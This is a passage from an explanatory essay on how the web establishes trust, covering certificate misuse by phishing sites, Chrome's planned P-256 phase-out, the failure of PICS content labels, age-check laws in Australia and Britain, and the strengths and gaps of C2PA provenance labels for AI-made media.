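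Critics could point to many phishing sites with valid certificates. Slashdot's *Over 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites* summarizes an analysis by Vincent Lynch, who worked for a certificate retailer. Over about a year, Let's Encrypt had issued 15,270 certificates containing the word "PayPal". From a sample of 1,000 domains, Lynch estimated that 96.7% of these certificates went to phishing sites, though he did not blame Let's Encrypt. Netcraft, a company that sells protection against phishing, blocked attacks on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates in the first three months of 2017. Of the phishing sites with certificates that it found, 96% had got them from Let's Encrypt or another issuer, Comodo. Netcraft argued that issuers should reconsider their approach when they can foresee misuse on this scale and combat it automatically.

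Aas is persuasive about content but less so about names. An issuer doesn't need to visit a site to notice the word "PayPal" in an application. Browser makers could have required every issuer to check for such names, as they did with certificate lifetimes, to keep criminals from moving to a laxer one. The rule would still have missed criminals who chose a name without the brand in it or hacked a legitimate site that already had a certificate. It would also have caught a customer's complaint site about PayPal. Registrars seem better placed to make the check, because they see the name earlier and can take it away altogether.

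Browsers had added to the trouble by teaching people for years to look for the padlock. Helme, a security researcher who defended Let's Encrypt, thought people read too much into such symbols. Issuers had tried to make the symbols mean more in 2007 with extended validation certificates, for which they also checked the buyer's legal identity. Browsers displayed the verified company name in green beside the address.

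Displaying a company's verified name in green in the address bar did not work. Collin Jackson and colleagues asked 27 people to classify 12 websites as genuine or fraudulent, and the green display did not help them recognize the attacks tested. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll spent $177 to register a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and buy a certificate in its name. Browsers displayed the name just as they did for the payment company Stripe. Google produced the most useful evidence when it removed the display for some Chrome users and found no meaningful change in their behaviour. Chrome and Firefox took the company name out of the address bar in 2019. In 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon, after a Google study in which only 11% of participants understood precisely what the padlock meant.

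### The protocol or the browser makers?

SSL could encrypt web traffic in 1995, but twenty years later fewer than half of Chrome's page loads used it or its successor, TLS, so a good mechanism was clearly not enough. It is harder to estimate how much of the later rise to 95% came from browser makers, because free certificates, hosting companies and the Snowden disclosures all contributed at about the same time.

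Software outside the browser uses the same protocol and often the same issuers, but the programs that Georgiev and colleagues tested had no browser maker behind them, and many skipped checks that every major browser made. A similar gap opened in October 2026, when a researcher discovered that eMudhra, an Indian issuer, had generated eight of its signing keys with too little randomness. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), anyone could have used them to impersonate any website. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that Firefox and Chrome blocked the keys on the day they received the report, Apple two days later and Microsoft three days later. Chrome users did not have to restart. Many other programs do not receive such notices, and accepted the keys until somebody updated the software.

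Browser makers probably deserve most of the credit for the certificate system and a large share for the spread of encryption. The protocol's designers deserve the credit for the protection that reaches everyone. For example, programmers who use TLS 1.3 don't have to configure anything to be safe from export ciphers.

A dispute over ciphers that began this month shows both at work. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, whose unreleased models had found the weaknesses, also said there was no immediate danger to the public (Johnson, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026). Nobody has publicly named the method at risk. On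 3 December, Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would reject any certificate whose issuer signs with a key on P-256, a popular elliptic curve (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026).

Hurst, who founded Google's certificate issuer, calculates that the rule affects about 23% of unexpired certificates, and that roughly two-thirds of these came from that issuer. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that Mozilla is also moving away from P-256 but has set no date, and quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who sees no sign of a practical break. The web can replace the curve without a new protocol because the designers of TLS left the choice of cryptographic method open. That freedom also kept export ciphers available for 15 years after anyone needed them, but this time a browser maker has set an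 end date.

Google now makes the most widely used browser, runs one of the largest certificate issuers and operates several of the public logs. It has been willing to accept burdens itself, as the P-256 rule shows, but website owners have no vote in its decisions. Governments have begun to contest this power, for good and bad reasons. In 2019 Kazakhstan told citizens to install a state certificate that would have let it read their encrypted traffic, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it. A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognize certificates from issuers that European governments approve and to display the verified identity. Hundreds of security researchers objected to the draft, fearing that browser makers could not remove a bad issuer quickly. The final text lets a browser maker take precautionary measures if it has substantiated concerns about a breach, but it must report those concerns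 to the authorities.

Government approval did not prevent the DigiNotar failure. DigiNotar also issued certificates for the Dutch state, and Mozilla at first exempted them from its ban because the government vouched for them. A few days later the government audited the company and withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla removed the exemption.

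## Why did early web content labels fail, and do age checks differ?

Browser makers spread encryption partly by putting websites without it at a disadvantage. In the 1990s, Microsoft and Netscape also built support for content labels into their browsers, but unlabelled sites faced no disadvantage unless a parent had turned on the filter. Few parents did, and hardly any sites carried labels.

A label is machine-readable information about a piece of content, which other software can use or ignore. The standard for these labels was the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS). Engineers at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's standards, began work on it in the summer of 1995, when several governments were planning to restrict what people could put online. The following year, the US Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send or show indecent material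 to minors over the internet.

In *PICS*, Resnick and Miller (1996) made the designers' case for leaving publishers alone and letting whoever is responsible for a reader control what that reader sees. They argued that any rule about what people may publish will be too strict for some readers and too loose for others. A page may suit a fifteen-year-old but not an eight-year-old, and a game that is fine at home may not be fine at school.

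A PICS label names the organization whose rating scheme it uses, gives the address of the page, and lists scores. Resnick and Miller's example has 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence. If a parent sets the language limit at 2, the filter blocks the page. The site's owner can put the label in the page or send it with the page. Anyone else can publish a label on a separate server, even without the owner's consent, so an organization that monitors hate speech could label neo-Nazi sites.

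### Six roles, none of them filled

Resnick, in *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ*, last revised in 1999, divides the work of labelling and filtering into six roles:

1. Choose a vocabulary. RSACi, an American rating scheme that began with video games, had four categories: language, nudity, sex and violence.
2. Assign the labels. RSACi left this to the owners of websites, while the filtering company CyberPatrol employed people to do it.
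3. Distribute the labels.
4. Write the filtering software, as Microsoft and IBM did.
5. Set the filtering rules. A parent could do this, or install rules that a trusted group, such as a local church, had already prepared.
6. Run the filter, on the child's computer or on a server between that computer and the internet.

Resnick writes that PICS "fills none of the six roles". Hydra's designers had kept some scheduling decisions in the kernel, but the designers of PICS specified only the formats that let six different organizations work together. They called PICS "values-neutral" because it could carry any vocabulary and criteria. In that sense it was neutral in purpose and treatment, but their critics were worried about its effects.

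### Lessig's attack

The best-known critic of PICS was Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, who called it "the devil" in *Tyranny in the Infrastructure* (1997). He agreed that PICS did not discriminate between viewpoints, since it would serve the Nazi Party as readily as the Jewish Defense League. But a filter can run anywhere between the publisher and the reader, so an employer, an internet provider or a government could install one as easily as a parent could. Lessig argued that the engineers had built the tools of censorship into the web, and he expected states such as China and Singapore to use them. He also expected the Supreme Court to strike down the Communications Decency Act, which it did that June, and Congress to respond by requiring filters. He warned that people who watched only for bad laws would miss restrictions built into software.

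Resnick agreed that if PICS made control easier, there would be more of it, but he expected local control to replace some central control, though he did not know how much. Parents and schools gain much more than governments from being able to mix labels and filters from different sources, because a government with a list of banned sites can buy one company's product. He also named one policy that would have been hard to impose without PICS, a law requiring everyone to filter according to labels from private organizations.

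Local control did not always mean individual choice. Resnick mentions that Boston required its public schools to install a filter on every computer with internet access.

In Australia, where the government was considering compulsory labels, Graham argued in *PICS Debate, September 1998* (1998) that W3C could not undo the effects of its work by publishing advice on responsible use. She noted that two of the ten signatories to such advice worked for a company that sold PICS filters for central servers. The company had advertised that its product took filtering out of the user's control. Resnick said such uses were not restricted through a licence because that would have made the technology less neutral and less appealing, and because W3C was not competent to decide who should have it.

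Joseph Reagle, a W3C policy analyst speaking for himself, replied to Graham that "neutral technology" made sense if a legitimate political process had already set the policy and the technology merely carried it out. But if a government is exceeding its authority, the technology helps determine the policy, and so it isn't neutral. Reagle concedes a good deal to Lessig here, because people who publish a standard for the whole world cannot choose which governments will use it.

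Lessig's prediction has held up less well than his principle. The blocking orders in France and Italy, for example, use lists of domain names and network addresses rather than labels, as Resnick expected. A censor who relied on PICS would also have had very few labels to use.

### Why bother?

Microsoft's Internet Explorer included the RSACi scheme from version 3 to version 6, and Netscape supported it too. An EU-funded project led to a successor organization, the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), whose members included large internet companies. ICRA replaced RSACi's four scales with yes-or-no statements about a site, such as whether it contained gambling. Site owners would label their own pages, and parents would set their browsers to filter by those labels or download ready-made rules from an organization they trusted.

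Archer, who worked on the ICRA project for more than eight years, describes what happened in *ICRAfail* (2009). When asked how many sites had labels, staff would say about 100,000 were in the database, but Archer doubts that as many as 10,000 ever carried one. Most of the companies on ICRA's own board never labelled their sites.

A filter that reads labels has to treat all unlabelled sites alike. Imagine a web of 10,000 sites, of which 9,500 are suitable for a ten-year-old and 500 are not. Suppose that 2% of the suitable sites and 20% of the unsuitable ones have labels, all of them accurate. (These numbers are invented, but Archer does report that adult sites were much more likely than others to label themselves.)

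| Rule for unlabelled sites | Suitable sites the child can open | Unsuitable sites the child can open |
|---|---|---|
| Block them | 190 of 9,500 | 0 of 500 |
| Allow them | 9,500 of 9,500 | 400 of 500 |

Blocking every unlabelled site deprives the child of 98% of the suitable web, while allowing unlabelled sites lets through 80% of what the parent wanted to block. If 90% of suitable and unsuitable sites alike had labels, blocking the unlabelled ones would leave the child 8,550 suitable sites, and allowing them would let through only 50 unsuitable ones. Labels become useful when nearly every site has them, and until then a site owner gains almost nothing by adding one. ICRA tried to solve this problem by concentrating on the hundred most popular sites, which receive a large share of all visits, but never persuaded them to add labels.

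Lessig and Resnick (1999) had explained this problem ten years earlier in *Zoning Speech on the Internet*, which they co-wrote after their public disagreement. They compared two default rules. If unlabelled material is forbidden, publishers have a strong reason to label, because they lose readers otherwise. But most of the web becomes inaccessible at first, and the public may be angry enough to get the rule reversed. If unlabelled material is allowed, a label can only reduce a publisher's audience. They thought sites might still label themselves if enough parents voluntarily chose the stricter rule. Too few parents did, and Archer suspects that only a handful would have done so even if every site had carried a label.

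Labels from third parties could have filled the gap, since they do not depend on the publisher. Reagle saw by 1998 that this was not happening because companies that paid people to rate the web wanted to keep their ratings secret and their customers loyal, and a common format would make it easier for customers to leave. Companies therefore sold filters with their own encrypted lists, and parents seemed content with them.

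Hardly anyone wanted to take responsibility for the filtering rules. According to Archer, very few ready-made sets ever appeared, including one from an organization that fights antisemitism and one from an academic who objected to pictures of smoking. Film classification boards refused to supply any because they would be blamed if a filter with their name on it let through a single bad site. A parent without a ready-made set had to work through 46 separate terms. ICRA's own filter was also poor software, funded by grants of about £30,000 at a time, and more than one user had to reformat a hard drive to remove it.

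ICRA ended its work in 2008. Filters survived because they had never depended on labels. They used lists of sites and automatic page analysis, which work whether or not a site's owner cooperates.

A much cruder label, "Restricted to Adults", did better. The American adult industry designed it as a single tag, identical on every page. Archer calls it technically naive but rather successful. The industry had a political reason to use it, since it wanted to avoid compulsory labels, and filter makers could treat the tag as one more clue without relying on it.

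In 2011 Eduardo Lima Martinez, who was building a site with photographs unsuitable for children, asked a W3C mailing list which PICS labels to use. He learned that hardly anything would read them. Lima Martinez (2011) protested that small developers had lost a simple tool and been offered a far too complicated replacement. In the same discussion, Dan Brickley, a web developer, argued that PICS had not simply failed, because it had shown lawmakers that filtering could follow each household's choices, using descriptions from many sources, and may have prevented cruder censorship. PICS also led to RDF, a general format for describing things on the web, which libraries, museums and scientists later used.

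Brickley has a point about the law. The court that first ruled against the Communications Decency Act described PICS in its findings, when few sites had labels. So the standard may have protected publishers from a bad law while doing very little for children. It mattered, but it is hard to call it a success by its designers' own aims.

Archer returned to the subject in *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail* because people keep proposing the same idea. Labels now exist for AI-made media and for posts on the social network Bluesky, for instance. He worries more about scams, grooming and recommendation algorithms than about unsuitable pages. A label on a page would not protect a child from a stranger who sends messages there.

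### Labelling people instead of pages

Lessig and Resnick also saw that a filter could rely on labelling the user instead of the content. They sketched a law under which a parent could put a browser into a "kids mode" that signals to every website that its user is a minor. The site would have to withhold material harmful to minors and could not collect data identifying the child. Adults would not have to do anything. Parents who wanted the protection would have a reason to switch it on, and the law would require sites to respond. Lessig and Resnick expected the setting to move eventually from the browser into the operating system, where a child could not avoid it by installing another browser.

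Governments have since chosen to act on the reader's age, though usually by requiring services to determine it themselves. In October 2025, W3C and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the internet's long-term technical direction, held a workshop on such laws. Engineers, regulators, campaigners and companies attended. Nottingham and Thomson (2026) summarize the discussion in the workshop's official report, RFC 9998, without claiming that everyone agreed.

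Workshop participants identified four roles. A verifier determines whether someone is in a certain age range, and a rater decides which content needs an age limit. A policy selector works out which rules apply to the user, for example based on their country. An enforcer keeps out anyone who does not qualify. The comparison with PICS in the second column is not from the workshop.

| Role | Nearest PICS roles | When a website checks age | With parental controls on a device |
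|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | Choose vocabulary, assign labels | Website | Website, device software or both |
| Policy selector | Set filtering rules | Website | Parental controls |
| Verifier | None | Outside company hired by the website | Parental controls |
| Enforcer | Run filter | Website | Device |

PICS did not need anyone to verify ages, because a parent who sets up a filter already knows how old the child is. When the website has to enforce the rule, someone who doesn't know the visitors must establish the age of each one.

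No method of checking age works well for everybody. Checks against official documents fail for people who have none. Software that estimates age from a face is often wrong by a few years, so a setting strict enough to exclude most fifteen-year-olds will also exclude many people who are old enough. Nottingham and Thomson report that this software is often much less accurate for people of African ancestry, who then have to go through more intrusive checks. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) concludes that no single kind of evidence is enough and that users should be able to choose among several. Cryptography can in principle prove that someone is over 18 without revealing anything else, but *Age-restrictions on the web and user privacy and safety*, a W3C staff member's personal post, cautions against relying on this before engineers have tested it thoroughly.

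### What the law changes

PICS specified a mechanism and left the policy open. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect on 10 December 2025, is nearly the opposite, because Parliament set the policy and left companies to find a mechanism. Companies assess for themselves whether the law covers them, and those covered must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Archer asked why anyone should bother, and under this law the reason is a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

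A law can also settle how services treat adults who can't or won't prove their age. A service has to either let them in or keep them out, just as a browser using PICS had to either show or block unlabelled websites. No browser maker was willing to shut off most of the web by blocking those sites. But a law can require services to keep out anyone who hasn't proved their age, and most adults will then go through a check to avoid losing access. This shuts out people who can't pass a check, and it burdens those who would rather not show a document to a company they have never heard of.

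Children who are shut out also have a reason to cheat, unlike websites that were deciding whether to label themselves. Workshop participants spoke of the "advanced persistent teenager", who has skill, motivation and plenty of spare time. Some also thought that laws that make one party liable give others little reason to help, even though an effective system may need device makers, services and parents to cooperate.

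Someone also has to decide whose word to accept about a person's age, much as browser makers decide which certificate issuers to trust. In Britain, the law requires "highly effective" checks, and the regulator, Ofcom, is investigating whether the device-level checks used for Pornhub qualify, according to Burt (2026) in *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar*. In Australia, Pornhub's owner, Aylo, has readmitted iPhone users whose age has been verified, according to McConvey (2026) in *Aylo backs Apple’s device-based age assurance model in Australia*. Aylo has an obvious interest in this model, since it leaves the checking to Apple.

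### Should the device do the checking?

The IAB took its first formal position on age checks in 2026. According to iTnews' *Internet Architecture Board says service-level age checks 'will fail'*, the Board believes that making each service check its users' ages will fail and leave young people less safe. Companies that check ages will accumulate sensitive data about everyone, which will attract thieves. Teenagers will turn to free virtual private networks of unknown origin, borrowed credentials and unofficial apps. Governments that try to block services that don't comply will need to see more of people's traffic, which puts pressure on encryption.

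The Board considers checks on the user's own device the most promising approach at present. A phone could confirm that its owner is old enough without revealing who they are or letting different sites link their visits. Apple and Google already offer something similar. On request, Apple's system can give an app the user's age range instead of their date of birth.

However, this would give device makers a good deal of power. Workshop participants raised this objection before the Board issued its statement. The Board answered that laws should specify outcomes and require open interfaces, so that no company becomes indispensable. Neither Apple's system nor Google's is an open standard.

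Open interfaces may not be enough if a device has to prove that its user is an adult. Under Lessig and Resnick's proposal, a device sends a signal only when its user is a child, so an adult can use any computer with any software. If a site instead refuses everyone whose device does not confirm that they are an adult, it needs some assurance that nobody has tampered with the device. The easiest assurance is a signed statement from the manufacturer that the device is running approved software. In an earlier statement, the IAB itself advised against systems that require proof of which software someone is running, because they make the internet less open. People who use an unusual or modified operating system could be unable to prove their age at all.

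The proposal has its own weakness, because a child using an old laptop that nobody has set up is indistinguishable from an adult.

### The first results from Australia

Many Australian children were ignoring social media age limits before the ban. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that 80% of children aged 8 to 12 used at least one social media service in 2024, although the services generally set a minimum age of 13.

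eSafety's *Early days* (2026) compares surveys of children and parents from November and December 2025 with others from March and April 2026, three months after the ban began. They belong to a two-year study of more than 4,000 children and families. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, which eSafety calls modest but statistically significant. That is a drop of about a fifth. Yet children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often as before, iTnews reports.

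Both findings can be true because the ban applies to accounts, and a child can still watch videos without logging in or by using a parent's account. The fall in accounts may be smaller than it looks if some children are now less willing to admit to having one. Since the ban covers the whole country, researchers have no similar group of Australian children outside it for comparison.

Three months is a short time, and services may improve their checks as regulators press them. Compulsion has produced more activity than PICS did, but it has not yet changed how often children use social media. Britain expects to introduce its own ban for under-16s in spring 2027 (Coogan Jobes, 2026, *Government confirms further online safety measures for young people*), and the government has also announced measures against people who get around age checks.

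KGI's *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (2026) suggests requiring safer defaults for young users instead of shutting them out. A recent settlement between Meta and nearly all US states is a partial example. According to iTnews, Meta will limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. unless their parents consent. Meta still has to work out who is a teenager, but its mistakes should do less harm, because an adult mistaken for a fifteen-year-old would face these limits but keep the account.

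## What does a C2PA label prove, and who acts on it?

Labels for web pages failed in the 1990s largely because few sites carried them. Engineers are now trying labels again for pictures, video and sound, because AI can produce convincing fakes of all three. The new labels record how a file was made, whereas the old ones described what was on a page. They also have more support than PICS did. Digital signatures protect them, many large technology companies have promised to use them, and since August 2026 the European Union and California have required AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

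The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that grew out of projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its labels, called Content Credentials, describe a file's provenance, meaning its origin and history. In October 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera that could attach them, and Adobe's editing programs and several image generators now attach them too. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on the coalition's steering committee. TikTok joined them in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

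### How the label works

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street. In its technical specification, C2PA (2026) describes how software should label a file, and C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) adds the details for AI-made media. The generator works roughly like this:

1. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. One gives the time, the name of the program and a code for the type of source. The code for an image made entirely by AI is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia".
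2. It computes a hash of the image, the kind of short fingerprint that certificate logs also use, and records it in another assertion.
3. It hashes every assertion and lists the results in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. The matching certificate usually identifies the company that makes the generator.
5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest, and usually embeds this in the image file.

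Let F be the image data, H the hash function, and A the assertion that contains H(F). The claim contains H(A), and the signature covers the claim. Altering a pixel changes H(F), so it no longer matches the hash in A. Rewriting A to match changes H(A), so it no longer matches the hash in the claim. Rewriting the claim invalidates the signature, and only someone with the private key can make a new one.

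Because the manifest sits inside the file, the hash has to skip the manifest's own bytes. C2PA lets software skip other parts of the file too, such as a photograph's location data, so people can remove private details later without invalidating the label.

If the user then brightens the sky in an editing program that supports C2PA, the program adds a second manifest, which records that the program opened an existing image, points to the first manifest, lists the changes and contains a hash of the new version. It can also mark which region an AI tool altered. Anyone who receives the result can check only the latest hash against the picture, because they don't have the earlier version. They can still read the earlier manifest and check who signed it.

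A validator is software that checks a label. It recalculates the hashes, verifies the signature, and looks for the issuer of the signer's certificate on a trust list, much as a browser does for a website. C2PA maintains an official list, but whoever runs the validator chooses which list to use and what to show people.

### What a valid label proves

A valid label shows that the holder of a particular key signed statements about a file, and that nobody has since changed the parts of it that the hash covers. The signer is normally the maker of the camera or software, not the person who used it. C2PA's *FAQs* explain that the core standard leaves out attribution to people and organizations to protect privacy. Another group publishes an *Identity Assertion* (2024) for people who want to add their names.

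Under the C2PA specification, a label should establish only that the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering. It does not show that the picture is true. The specification says that it "SHOULD NOT provide value judgments" about whether a file's history is good or bad. The Hydra team likewise built the checks and left security to others.

A picture with a valid C2PA label can still mislead. A genuine photograph of an old flood keeps its valid label when somebody posts it as today's news, and a camera pointed at a screen will sign its photograph of a fake image. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study from Microsoft, which helped found C2PA. They write that a viewer's trust in the content should depend on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

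A missing label is even weaker evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent", because labelling is voluntary and a screenshot removes the manifest. A picture without a label may come from an AI model, an old camera, or a new camera whose owner sent the photograph through a messaging app that removed the label.

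### From the generator to the feed

At least five things have to happen before a viewer learns from a label that the image of the flooded street is AI-made, and C2PA controls none of them. The table uses invented percentages to show what would happen if each step worked for 80% of the images that reached it.

| Step | Who has to act | Images still on track |
|---|---|---|
| Attach a label | Maker of the generator | 80% |
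| Keep it while saving, editing and sending the file | User and makers of other software | 64% |
| Read it when the file arrives | Social media platform | 51% |
| Display a notice | Social media platform | 41% |
| Notice and understand it | Viewer | 33% |

The last figure is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Even if every participant does its job four times out of five, about two-thirds of the images still reach people without an effective warning. For 80% of images to reach people with one, each step would have to work about 96% of the time.

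Multiplying the rates assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. If the same 20% of images failed at every step, 80% would get through, and if a different 20% failed at each step, none would. Real failures probably cluster, because they depend on which companies' products someone uses.

### What the audits found

*Indicator*, a publication that investigates online deception, has tested most of this chain. For its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. The match with the invented example is a coincidence. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

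Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit in March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

The explanation for LinkedIn's and Pinterest's identical scores comes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets standards for news media. OpenAI and Google put the code for AI-made media inside a C2PA manifest, but they use different versions of the standard. Meta writes the same code into an older, unsigned kind of photo information. According to IPTC, the platforms differ in what they read:

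| Platform | OpenAI's label | Google's label | Meta's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Read | Read | Missed |
| Pinterest | Read | Missed | Read |
| Instagram | Missed | Missed | Read in some cases |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each handled two generators out of three, which would explain their 67%. Both failures could be fixed without a research breakthrough. IPTC recommends that generators write the code in both places, and platforms could read both. The C2PA coalition can publish a format, but it cannot make even its own members use it. Meta helps to steer the coalition, yet its generator did not attach C2PA labels and its largest photo platform apparently did not read them.

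These audits were also an easy test. Indicator checked whether platforms would label content from generators whose makers had promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people can use a tool that adds no label, or remove the label before posting. An earlier *Washington Post* test, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, found that no platform tested kept the Content Credentials on an AI-made video. Only YouTube showed a notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it.

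Labels are rarer still on ordinary websites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* describes Metawatch, a program that checks images from websites for C2PA labels. By 1 July 2026 it had found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own site and the rest from news sites, so the figure probably describes news publishing better than the web as a whole. Thirteen of the labels were valid. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one belonged to an image that had changed after signing, which typically happens when a website's delivery system recompresses it.

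### Is the reader's trust earned?

When a label does reach readers, it seems to increase their trust. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, ran an online experiment with 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each person judged six previews of news articles with pictures. Some previews had a provenance label, at one of three levels of detail, and others had none. People who saw labels rated the images as more transparent and credible and trusted the news source more.

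The experiment measured perceptions, so it does not show whether people became better at telling true pictures from misleading ones. Some of the extra trust is reasonable, because a reader who already relies on Agence France-Presse benefits from proof that a photograph really came from the agency. IPTC keeps an *Origin Verified News Publishers List* for this purpose. But the label is not evidence that the agency's caption is accurate.

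How much a label should raise a reader's confidence depends on how much more common it is on genuine pictures than on deceptive ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of genuine news photographs and 2% of deceptive images carry a valid label from a camera. By Bayes' rule, a label multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 20/2, or 10. A reader who initially thought the picture had a 50% chance of being genuine should raise that to about 91%. The absence of a label multiplies the odds by 80/98, so the same reader should lower the estimate only to about 45%. If forgers could obtain labels as easily as photographers do, the factor of 10 would fall to 1 and a label would provide no evidence.

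### The Nikon forgery

In September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that forgers could obtain a C2PA label. He used a flaw in one of the Nikon Z6 III's shooting modes to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service that issued certificates to its cameras. This stopped new users from getting certificates but did not affect cameras that already had them, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued and promised a fix.

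Revoking a certificate protects people only if validators check for revocation. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested the forged image months later. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. C2PA had made the check optional to protect privacy, because a validator that queries an issuer about a certificate may reveal what its user is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators could download lists of revoked certificates instead, which would be more private, but C2PA's rules forbid this.

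Horshack got the camera's key to sign a false statement, much as DigiNotar's keys once did. This didn't break any cryptographic standards, although C2PA claims in its FAQs that "faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards". In this reference's terms, C2PA meant forgery detection to be an embedded property, but it is an open one because revocation checks are optional. A validator can follow the rules and still accept a picture whose certificate the manufacturer has withdrawn.

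Golaszewski and colleagues found similar gaps. They replaced an image's trusted timestamp without detection, because the signed data doesn't refer to it. They also changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which the phone had stored among the bytes that the hash skips. An unaltered image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later. The team concludes that people should not yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. It adds that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard include some of its suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of its concerns.

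### From an informal list to a conformance programme

At first, C2PA's own website for checking labels used an interim trust list. In 2025 the coalition launched a conformance programme with an official list. A company that wants its camera or software to sign labels applies to the programme and, if it passes, can get a certificate from an approved issuer. The certificate records how strictly the programme assessed the product. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, though validators may still accept it.

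The arrangement resembles the browser makers' root programmes but is much weaker. A website that loses its certificate loses its visitors, but most people see no difference between an image with a valid label and one without, so a company loses little by staying outside the programme.

People also disagree about how much the programme checks. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* states that the programme validates whether a product correctly creates, signs and reads manifests. Golaszewski and colleagues describe certification as largely self-reported, with no examination of a product's functions or source code. Validators gave contradictory results for the Nikon image, which supports the second account, at least for validators.

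In 2026, the research organization RAND published a commentary called "Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security". According to Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*, it warns against promising more security than these systems can deliver. That criticism applies more to the FAQs' claim about forgery than to the specification, which carefully states what a label means.

### Putting a lost label back

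C2PA acknowledges that its design offers no protection against the complete removal of a manifest. To make a removed manifest recoverable, it links the manifest to the picture itself as well as to the file. The generator hides an identification number in the image as a watermark, a pattern of changes too slight for people to see, and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If the manifest is removed, a validator can read the number from the picture and fetch the copy. A validator can also find the copy without a watermark by computing a fingerprint from the image's visible features and searching a database for a close match. *Content Credentials*, 2025 guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, describes both methods.

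Young and colleagues think a signed manifest combined with a watermark can support high-confidence results if a secure system created both. They reject fingerprints for this purpose because they are expensive at scale and less reliable, but still consider them useful to human investigators.

Watermarks fix only the second step in the table. The generator's maker still has to add one, and a platform still has to look for it and tell its users. Watermarks also create a new problem, because an attacker with access to a detector can keep altering and testing an image until the detector finds nothing. Young and colleagues therefore want extra safeguards before companies open their detectors to the public.

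Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. For example, someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could make a trivial change to it with an AI tool. If a platform then displays only a general AI notice, viewers may dismiss the whole photograph. They recommend showing people where the edits are. C2PA's format allows platforms to do this but does not require it.

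### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). People who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must also disclose this, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Nobody has to mark material that was in circulation before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the business federation FEDIL notes.

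The Act does not require C2PA. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026, and Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer the public a free tool for detecting it. The requirement to offer a public tool is in tension with Microsoft's advice about public detectors. On 12 August, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of the detectors.

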